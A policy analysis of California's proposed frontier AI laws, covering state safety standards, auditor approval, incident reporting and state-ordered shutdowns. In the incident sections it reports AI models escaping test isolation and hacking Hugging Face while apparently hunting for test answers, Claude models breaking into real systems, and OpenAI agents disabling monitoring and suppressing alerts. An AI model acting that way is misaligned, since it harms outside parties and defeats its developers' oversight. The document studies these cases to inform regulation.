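Several safety groups wanted Newsom to go faster. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, said that the technology "is not waiting on the legislative calendar" and urged the governor to call a special session or use existing authorities, without specifying which. Unless he declares an emergency, Newsom has few powers that could bind private companies, so the planned order is a much smaller step than the one AVERI requested. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, also called on Newsom and the Legislature to act now, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). His group later sponsored Becker's bill.

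The governor's office gathered these reactions under a headline about leaders who "celebrate" Newsom's framework, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. Some supporters still named problems that take time to solve. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report but noted that it leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the verification organizations. This decision is central because an auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Bullock also said the quality of the incident reporting rules would depend a lot on the details of the text. Andrew Freedman, who wants the state to act with "all deliberate speed", expected legitimate disagreements over logistics, timing and costs.

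Becker said on 7 December that he was still working out what independent evaluation under his bill would cost. Legislators could reasonably want that figure before voting for an urgency clause.

Business groups have not usually welcomed this kind of law. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, both opposed SB 53 in 2025, and mandatory standards would give them more to oppose. These groups benefit most from the normal timetable, which allows months of hearings and amendments like those that weakened SB 53. But the hearings also give engineers and lawyers a chance to find mistakes in a bill, so lawmakers who skip them to avoid lobbyists would lose some useful criticism.

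Newsom bristled at the suggestion that he was trying to steer the next administration, adding that he was "getting their act together" so that "we can land the damn plane". It isn't clear whether "their" meant the agencies or Becerra's team, but either way he did not really deny wanting to affect what happens after he leaves.

Newsom told CBS News in October 2025 that he would seriously consider running for president after the 2026 midterm elections, and many people expect him to run. He could cite an order on AI safety in a campaign, and it would do him little political harm, since Becerra will have to find the money and deal with the companies. His office has also presented the issue in national terms. In its release on the November report, it contrasted California with President Trump, who it said "leaves AI companies to police themselves".

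But the push for these laws began before Newsom's December announcement, and it doesn't depend on him. Kuang linked Newsom's September order to alarm about AI systems that had gone out of control. In late October, legislators questioned AI company executives and experts at a committee hearing and called for "comprehensive" safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). By then Becker had announced his bill. Bonta, who has his own reasons to want stronger powers, said on 7 December that he was "not holding [his] breath" for Congress to pass such a law.

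Ambition and real concern about AI could both lead Newsom to issue the same order, so its timing is weak evidence of which matters more to him. The order would give him little control over Becerra, who can cancel it on his first day. If Newsom mainly wanted credit, a vague order would be enough, because he could get most of the credit from the announcement. The tasks he assigns will be better evidence of his intentions than anything he said in San Francisco, especially if they include dull work such as hiring staff and estimating costs, which Becerra will need done whichever bills pass.

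## Setting safety standards and approving independent auditors

SB 53 lets each company decide how safe its AI models have to be. If the new bills pass, the state would decide instead, and independent organizations would check whether companies meet its standards. California already has two laws about such organizations, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither sets a level of safety for them to check or requires AI companies to hire them.

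### State standards in place of company promises

Under GovOps's plan, independent testing would start during training and continue after release. Testing only just before release would miss some of the danger. Bonta said that experimental versions of OpenAI's models escaped the company's control over the summer and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Focal News. Evaluators can test unfinished versions for dangerous abilities during training, then check after release whether an update or a new tool has made the model riskier.

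The contents of the standards are less clear. The Lost Coast Outpost story on the report mentions safety, security and transparency, and says the state would refer to national and international standards. This would save GovOps some work, but existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, mostly describe how a company should organize its risk management and don't set a limit on acceptable risk. It's fairly easy to require a company to test whether its model can help someone build a biological weapon, but much harder to define how much help is unacceptable. Without such a limit, companies would still make that decision themselves.

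Experience with SB 53 gives the state a reason to try setting a minimum standard for safety frameworks. More than a year after Newsom signed the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still list the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices California has to make. The law gives companies a reason to be vague, because the Attorney General can seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own framework. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards takes less legal risk than one that promises a specific test before every release. A state minimum would limit how far companies could reduce their obligations by promising less.

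Illinois lawmakers took a middle course in 2026 by passing SB 315. The bill requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors every year, according to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 813. The auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Such an audit can catch a developer that doesn't follow its framework, but a developer with a weak framework can pass easily.

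The best argument for leaving standards to companies is that they can change their frameworks at any time, while a state regulation can easily take seven months or more from public notice to taking effect. California could ease this problem with a regulation that names the dangers and the required level of safety but lets evaluators choose the tests. SB 813 takes a similar approach by requiring organizations that apply for approval to propose their own benchmarks and methods.

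### McNerney's second attempt at standards

The provisions McNerney dropped from SB 813 in the summer are probably the best available guide to his plan for state standards and mandatory evaluations. Until 24 August, the bill would have created a state commission to write standards. The version in the Assembly analysis gave the commission seven members, including one from a large AI business, one from a small AI business, an academic, a representative of workers and the Attorney General.

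The commission would have written two kinds of standard. The minimum standard would have covered compliance with existing California law, so it would not have required any new level of safety. The advanced standard would have covered foreseeable risks, including misuse, and whether the remaining risk was acceptable given the system's purpose, but assessment against it would have been voluntary. To carry out GovOps's recommendation, McNerney would have to make something like the advanced standard compulsory, at least for the most capable models, which is a much bigger step than restoring the text he lost.

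The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for fields as different as health care, finance and cybersecurity. This is a fair criticism of a commission for all of AI, but it applies less to standards for a few severe dangers in frontier models. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, welcomed the removal of the commission and the state standards in August. It still called the rest of the bill "premature", even though the amended text made clear that no developer had to hire an auditor.

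In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other associations also objected that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent", without standard procedures or rules of professional conduct. Lawmakers had tried several times to require audits, but none of these requirements had become law as of July 2026. An early version of SB 53, for example, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year. The Assembly's analysts concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could do audits and how. SB 813 and AB 1405 now provide much of that framework, so opponents will find it harder to argue that mandatory audits must wait for one.

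### What SB 813 and AB 1405 already provide

SB 813 lets the state approve organizations that assess the risks of AI systems. Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, companies, universities, nonprofits and individuals can apply to become independent verification organizations. Applicants must show their competence and describe their methods. GovOps must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and can reach conclusions without the assessed company controlling them. The organization may charge that company market rates, but it can't accept payment that depends on the result.

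GovOps must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organization, taking into account problems such as misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. Each approved organization must report annually to GovOps and the Legislature on its methods and relevant changes to its governance and funding. It does not have to tell them what it found at any particular company.

The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". Companies get one modest benefit from taking part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, but the audit doesn't settle the case. A company might pay for an audit partly so it can present the results to a jury.

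AB 1405 covers a different kind of check: audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California law. From 2029 anyone who does these audits must register, but the text published by CalMatters does not require GovOps to test an auditor's skill first. The auditor pays a fee and supplies information, including a description of its services in up to 500 words, any certifications and its standard procedures. The registry will therefore work more like a business directory than a licensing system, but GovOps can investigate complaints and remove an auditor after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem.

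The independence rules in AB 1405 are more specific than those in SB 813. An auditor can't have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't audit its own work. It also can't assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on its audit. Earlier versions of the bill also banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but lawmakers dropped this. Auditors can now join the company as soon as the audit ends, as long as they don't discuss the job before then.

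Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market. These firms know a lot about independence and record-keeping, but not necessarily about whether an AI model can hide its abilities during a test.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
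| Status | Independent verification organization | Registered AI auditor |
| Main work | Assessing the risks of AI systems and models | Checking the controls a company needs to comply with state law |
| How to get the status | GovOps judges expertise, methods and independence | The auditor supplies information and pays a fee |
| Do auditors need it? | No | Yes, for covered audits from 1 January 2029 |
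| Must AI companies hire one? | No | No |
| Who must receive the findings? | The law does not specify anyone | The audited company |

Neither law gives auditors a right to see a company's models or internal documents. AB 1405 requires an auditor to describe any important gaps in its access, but only in its report to the company that refused access. Unless the new bills add a right of access, as Illinois lawmakers did in SB 315, the state might learn very little from mandatory audits.

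State standards would also change what AB 1405 covers. Today an evaluator can probably test a model's hacking ability without registering, because no California law limits that ability. If the state adopts a binding limit, checking whether a company complies with it would probably count as a covered audit.

### Choosing, paying and policing auditors

GovOps recommends that California license verification organizations and revoke the license of any that loses its independence or technical expertise. Approval under SB 813 mainly helps an organization's reputation. If audits become compulsory and only licensed organizations can do them, an auditor that lost its license would be shut out of the whole market, so auditors would have a strong reason to be careful. But if only three organizations hold licenses, officials may hesitate to revoke one because AI companies would have only two auditors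 to choose from. The state should therefore also have milder penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients.

A license wouldn't remove the pressure to please clients. Rif Saurous works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. At a California Senate hearing in October, Saurous said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs will keep working with them, the Lost Coast Outpost reported. SB 813's ban on payments that depend on results doesn't solve this, because a company that dislikes a report can choose another auditor next time.

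The pressure can exist even when an auditor charges nothing. METR's investigation of how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. There is no sign that this distorted METR's findings, but an investigator who relies on the company for such an expensive resource can't easily continue if the company stops providing it.

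#### Should the state assign auditors?

GovOps recommends that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies choose their own auditors. Auditors could then criticize a company without risking their next contract.

Evidence from pollution control suggests that this can work. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories that normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The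 researchers also had other people recheck some readings, so assignment alone may not explain all of the improvement.

It would be harder to get the same result with AI. A second inspector can measure a factory's emissions again, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous and have no standard instrument to settle it. Assigning auditors also requires having enough qualified ones to choose from. A specialist in biological weapons may be the wrong person to assess a model's hacking skills, and a company could reasonably refuse to share its secrets with an organization that has close ties to a competitor.

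Still, the state could start with a limited version. GovOps could keep a list of approved organizations for each type of risk, let a company reject one for a stated conflict of interest, and then choose the auditor from the rest. Companies would pay into a state fund, which would pay the auditor. An auditor's next contract would then depend less on giving the company a favorable report, and officials would not have to run the tests themselves.

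Responding to the November report, Cuéllar said Anthropic was encouraged by the discussion of independent evaluation, but he did not endorse state assignment. Anthropic had already published a framework in June that went well beyond current California law, and the Assembly analysis quotes that framework at length. Under the framework, evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer, would see its full risk report and most capable models, and would publish their own review. Anthropic also suggested using government money or a shared fund to keep evaluators financially independent. A public fund would work well with state assignment, but a company as large as Anthropic can afford to comply with such rules more easily than a smaller competitor.

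#### Inside the lab or visiting?

In the September order, Newsom raised the option of having auditors work inside a lab. They could follow a model throughout its training and talk to the engineers who built it. They could also work on the lab's own machines, so the lab wouldn't have to send out copies of the model that someone might steal.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. It limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, partly because inspectors tend to become friendly with the people they see every day. California would need a similar rule, especially if its auditors worked for private organizations that could lose the contract.

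Visiting auditors would cost less than on-site ones and could each cover several companies. But a company that knows when they are coming can prepare, and a model can change a lot between visits. On-site auditors make the most sense at the few labs that train the most capable models, with occasional visits elsewhere.

#### Paying for CalCompute

GovOps's suggested surcharge on audit fees would fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the cluster would support safety testing as well as AI research. Becerra supported funding it during his campaign. If CalCompute gave auditors computing power, they would depend less on free credits from the companies they investigate, but they would still need those companies' cooperation to test models that aren't public.

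The surcharge probably wouldn't raise much money. Suppose five companies each pay auditors $10 million a year and the state adds 10 percent. That would bring in $5 million, enough for about a dozen inquiries that use as much computing as METR's but far too little to build a large cluster. A surcharge would also add more to the price of a thorough audit than a superficial one. If audits stayed voluntary, some companies would buy fewer.

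A charge on AI companies to fund university research might also be hard to pass. Since voters approved Proposition 26 in 2010, the state constitution has treated most charges as taxes unless they pay for something like a service to the payer or the reasonable cost of regulating the payer. This charge looks a lot like a tax, and a tax increase needs a two-thirds vote in each house. McNerney and Becker could avoid the problem by leaving CalCompute out of their bills and asking for money for it in the regular state budget.

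### Which companies and models the rules would cover

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations could cause serious problems for the new system. A developer falls under the law if even one of its models is above the threshold, but its smaller models are exempt from the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incidents. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 are below the threshold.

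The table shows how the definitions apply to four invented companies that each release a new model.

| Company | Computing power for the new model | Is it a large frontier developer? | Must its framework cover the new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $5 billion, trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations last year | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Revenue of $5 billion, has never gone above 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | No | No |
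| Revenue of $5 billion, adds 3 × 10^25 operations to an old model that took 8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 in total | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue of $50 million | 2 × 10^26 | No, only a frontier developer | No, but it must publish a transparency report |

The second company is the most worrying because, if it trained its models efficiently enough, it could have some of the most capable AI in the world and no duties under SB 53. The third company shows that a small upgrade can also push a model over the threshold, because the law adds the computing power used in later training to the original amount.

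SB 53 is less clear about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Its definition of a frontier model doesn't mention the technique, so the computing power used to train the large model may not count toward the small one's total. A lab could keep its largest model for internal use, where SB 53 would apply, and release a distilled version that falls below the threshold.

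Outsiders can't easily tell which models SB 53 covers. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have usually been too high, and the law doesn't require companies to publish the real figures. Anthropic publishes safety reports on models of any size, but if it stopped doing so for a model below the law's computing threshold, the Attorney General could not fine it under SB 53.

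GovOps may want a broader test, but the published summaries of its report don't include one. In his release, Governor Newsom promises standards for every company and independent oversight of "powerful AI models". This could mean basic rules for everyone and audits only for the most capable systems. Neither the release nor the CalMatters story explains how the state would decide which models are powerful.

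Lawmakers could define the covered models in several ways. One is to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. This would be simple but would cover many weaker models, and better training methods would eventually make the new threshold outdated too. Amodei called for mandatory testing of models "above a threshold of compute" in his June essay on AI policy. If lawmakers used SB 53's threshold for this, most of the models his company released in 2026 would be exempt.

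A test based on what a model can do would fit the purpose better and address Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. But someone would have to measure a model's abilities to find out whether the law covers it. The developer would usually measure them first, and it would have a reason to want a low score.

Becker's bill would cover the five labs moving fastest. He did not name them, according to Focal News. A relative test never becomes outdated, but the state would need a way to measure speed, and a lab might not know whether it was covered until it saw the ranking. The sixth-fastest lab would have no duties under the bill, even if it was only slightly behind the fifth.

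For now, covering companies rather than individual models is probably the most practical solution. The bills could apply to any AI developer with more than $500 million in revenue and require audits of its most capable models, however it trained them. This would cover Anthropic's smaller models and the second company in the table. Lawmakers could add a separate test based on a model's abilities to cover small companies with unusually dangerous models. The Department of Technology's advice on SB 53's definitions is due on 1 January, so lawmakers should have it before the first hearings.

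### Too few auditors

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the organizations and experts who can check what AI companies tell the state. Companies, regulators and auditors compete for the same small group of experts, and the companies can usually pay the most. Since working on the guide, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, another of its writers has joined Cal OES, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

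The new bills would quickly increase demand for auditors. Becker wants independent evaluators to verify monthly reports from five labs, which would mean at least 60 reviews a year, not counting audits under McNerney's standards. If the state requires more checks than qualified people can do, auditors will have to rush them or hire unqualified staff.

If the state waits for more auditors before requiring audits, it could wait indefinitely, because few people will start an auditing organization while companies can decline to hire one. A legal requirement would create steady demand and give investors and universities a reason to train auditors. The state could begin with one full audit a year at the largest labs and add more frequent checks as the number of auditors grows.

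Newsom ordered GovOps to publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, but neither his order nor SB 813 sets a deadline for approving the first organization. If Becerra signed an urgency bill in March that required audits immediately, companies would have no approved organization to hire. Anthropic's framework would give developers six months after enactment, which might still be too short in California. The bill could make audits mandatory six months after GovOps has approved three organizations. It would also need a fixed final date so that slow approvals couldn't postpone them indefinitely.

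## Reporting incidents and shutting down a dangerous model

Auditors will miss some dangers, so GovOps also recommended requiring companies to report more incidents to the state, and to report them sooner. Another recommendation would let the state order a company to shut down a model. The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face is a good test of both ideas, because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it.

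### What companies must report now

The act that the California Legislature passed in 2025 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
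- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes a death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Developers have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it leads to an injury, however capable the model is. The rule on catastrophic risk is even narrower, because SB 53 reserves that term for mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the rule on deception can require a report before any harm occurs.

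A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule has a serious gap, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose an escaped model gets into a hospital's computers and could switch off life-support equipment. Until the model harms a patient, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone, unless the deception rule applied.

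In a short report, the developer gives the date of the event, describes it, explains why it qualifies and states whether it involved internal use of the model. The public can't obtain these reports, but Cal OES and the Attorney General may share them with other officials. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and the Legislature an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. If few incidents have met the definition, the first summary will give lawmakers little of the evidence the law was meant to provide.

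### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, whose safeguards it had reduced for the test. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's research systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI had not instructed the models to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test.

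About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, data or applications. No injuries were reported.

Hugging Face reported a security incident the week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. But Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier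 signs of trouble.

State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's text mostly supports them. The rules on model weights and loss of control don't apply because no one was killed or injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

The deception rule comes closest to applying. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive its own staff, so the exception for tests might not apply. But a model can break through a security control without deceiving anyone, and OpenAI could argue that an attempt to cheat on a test didn't show a greater risk of mass death. A company that makes this judgment about itself has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't have to report.

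Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has since asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. This would help with a model that hasn't yet used enough computing power to count as a frontier model. But Cal OES's form must already include a question about internal use, so the act doesn't exempt a model just because it is unreleased. If lawmakers extended the law but still required reports only for incidents that cause injury, a similar attack could go unreported again.

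SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would probably have covered the attack. It would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. This included incidents in which a model acted on its own or its controls failed badly. Pho reported that Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

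OpenAI must have known about the attack by 21 July. The table shows when each deadline would have fallen if the company had discovered the attack that day or on 16 July, an illustrative date from the week of Hugging Face's announcement. The SB 53 dates assume that the rule applied.

| Rule | Does it cover the attack? | Deadline if discovered 16 July | Deadline if discovered 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
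| SB 53, normal deadline of 15 days | No, according to state officials | 31 July | 5 August |
| SB 53, 24 hours for imminent danger | No | 17 July | 22 July |
| SB 1047, 72 hours | Probably | 19 July | 24 July |
| GovOps's proposal, 48 hours | Yes, if loss of control counts without an injury | 18 July | 23 July |

If OpenAI made the discovery on 16 July, its public statement came ten days before SB 53's normal deadline but three days after the proposed 48-hour deadline. The shorter deadline probably wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days after it happened. A quick report would mainly have let the state warn other companies and ask what else the models had done.

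SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline also starts only when a company "discovers" an incident, even if it should have noticed weeks earlier, so companies with poor monitoring get more time to report. SB 1047 would have started the deadline when a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. Lawmakers could easily copy this rule into the new bills. Under that rule, OpenAI's first report might have been due before the attack on Hugging Face began, if the earlier breakouts had counted as incidents.

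### How wide the new definition should be

In his September order, Newsom asked about cases in which developers lose control of a model. The governor's release on the November report calls for expanded incident reporting. Lawmakers still have to decide how much to require.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends a broad reporting rule that would cover near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. Near-miss reports can help developers prevent a repeat, notice new risks and check whether their safeguards work.

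OpenAI prefers something narrower. Constantin reported that the company wants the law to cover conduct that could defeat another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This would include the attack on Hugging Face but might leave out other events from 2026.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI's definition would probably cover most or all of these break-ins, but SB 53's deception rule almost certainly wouldn't, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

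*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a different kind of mistake, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems, so OpenAI's definition would probably exclude the episode, though a rule on near misses could include it.

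*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says that OpenAI reported a more worrying problem the same month, when agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Such a case need not involve another company's security or data, so OpenAI's proposed wording might not cover it. Yet these may be the most important incidents to report, because a developer can't stop its agents if it can't see what they are doing.

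Serious incidents could still go unreported under a wider definition if it kept SB 53's computing threshold, because the act only encourages companies to report incidents involving models below that threshold. The bills therefore need to change which models the reporting rules cover, as well as which events.

Critics doubt that anyone can define a serious incident well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed to the federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. This is a good reason for California to put clear examples in the statute instead of leaving the definition entirely to a regulation. The statute could require a company to report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, disables monitoring or copies its own weights.

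Too many reports could also be a problem. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to state investigators in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to Xinhua, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. If five companies each reported 80 incidents a year, Cal OES would have 400 to read on top of its work on wildfires and earthquakes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident reports among the decisions California has to make early.

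Lawmakers could require companies to report within 48 hours when a model reaches an outside system or disables monitoring, and to submit a quarterly list of near misses they contained. Large developers already send Cal OES a summary of internal risks about every three months, so the list would add little paperwork.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that SB 53's existing reports may become a formality that teaches officials little. The new reports could too if nobody follows them up. GovAI's brief recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data companies must preserve, and checks that developers have fixed the cause. These measures would cost more than collecting forms, but the state would learn more from ten proper investigations than from 400 brief descriptions.

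### Getting fast and honest reports

A 48-hour deadline would be strict but not unusual. New York's RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, sets a 72-hour limit, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets initial deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI told EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, according to GovAI, although California's law didn't require a report to Cal OES.

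A first report can be a few sentences long. That should ease companies' reasonable concern that they won't understand a complicated incident within two days, and that their engineers should spend the time containing it. SB 53 already allows developers to amend their reports, and the new bills could require a fuller account two weeks later.

In October, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process, Hoefer reported. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter, even if it doesn't require companies to send reports to California. The state could therefore tighten its law and still receive fewer reports, unless lawmakers require companies to send it copies of their federal reports.

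Getting companies to be candid will be harder, and California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why. He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, alleging that it had knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. His office argued in its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

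Bonta's suit relies on two general laws, against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He asks the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, take the profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum, but the court-ordered changes are probably the bigger threat. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab had identified.

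The investigation revealed dozens of incidents that the public hadn't heard about, which is a strong argument for mandatory reporting. But other companies have now seen Bonta use OpenAI's admissions against it in court, and their lawyers will probably tell them to report as little as the law allows.

GovAI suggests testing a "safe harbor", which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly. Similarly, pilots in the United States who promptly report an unintentional violation can often avoid a penalty. An AI safe harbor could reduce fines for companies that report an incident on time, but not for those that hide it or ignore repeated warnings. Bonta would have to accept a limit on his power to punish companies, which may be difficult while he is suing one.

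### Protecting employees and contractors who report

Companies won't report what their managers don't know or want to hide, so the state also needs information from the people who work there. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments that narrowed the protections to this group. GovOps recommends extending them to contractors and former employees, according to the Lost Coast Outpost.

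Employees who qualify have fairly strong protection. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people at the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

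But the first person to notice a problem may have a different job. An engineer who maintains the test servers might see agents reaching the internet before anyone on the safety team does. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a company can do something dangerous without breaking a law. If lawmakers extend SB 53's protections to contractors but keep the rule about job duties, this engineer still won't qualify. Protecting everyone who works for a frontier developer would be simpler.

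Former employees can't be fired, but they still need protection because they may hold shares in the company or have signed agreements not to criticize it. In 2024, after public criticism, OpenAI released former employees from agreements that had put their equity at risk if they spoke against it.

The new bills should also widen what people can safely report. An employee who warned about something like the Hugging Face attack might struggle to show a danger of mass death or $1 billion in damage. The act's list of protected recipients also doesn't name Cal OES, the office that collects incident reports. Wider protection wouldn't have to expose trade secrets to competitors, since it could still cover only reports made to officials or within the company.

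### Who could order a shutdown

Under GovOps's shutdown plan, developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut down their models, and outside organizations would verify their procedures. The state could then order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

SB 53 contains neither part. A California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis of a 2025 draft that the bill would make companies disclose information about their ability to shut down a model but wouldn't require them to have that ability. The signed act doesn't mention shutdown.

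SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a covered model before they began training it. This meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to explain in advance when they would use this ability. The bill gave no agency the power to order a shutdown directly, so the Attorney General would have had to sue and ask a judge for an injunction.

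Newsom is now promoting a stronger measure than the kill switch in the bill he vetoed in 2024. Under that bill, the state would have made sure the company had a kill switch, but the company would have controlled it. Under GovOps's plan, officials could order the company to use it.

The published accounts of the plan leave most of the details to lawmakers.

| Question | What the plan provides | What lawmakers still have to decide |
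|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | "The state" | Whether this means the governor, the director of Cal OES or a judge |
| When? | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act | What counts as an emergency, and whether a long delay counts as a refusal |
| On what evidence? | No published standard | How likely and how severe the harm must be, and who must confirm it |
| With what appeal? | No published procedure | Whether the company gets a hearing before or after the shutdown, and how soon |
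| For how long? | No published limit | When the order expires, and what the company must do to restart the model |

The first bills may not give the state the power to order a shutdown. KTVU's account of the December package mentions shutdown plans but not state orders. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", so he will presumably want more than plans.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that lawmakers can authorize a shutdown in one sentence, but that it is much harder to decide what evidence to require, who has the authority to order it and what procedure would work. Supporters can reply that the state would use the power only as a last resort, when a company won't act on its own, but that still doesn't tell a company what to expect. Companies would probably also challenge an order on constitutional grounds.

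California's Administrative Procedure Act is a reasonable starting point. It lets an agency issue an emergency decision when an immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare requires immediate action. The agency should first give the company notice and a chance to respond, if practical. It must begin a full proceeding within 10 days, and the company can ask a court to review the decision in the meantime.

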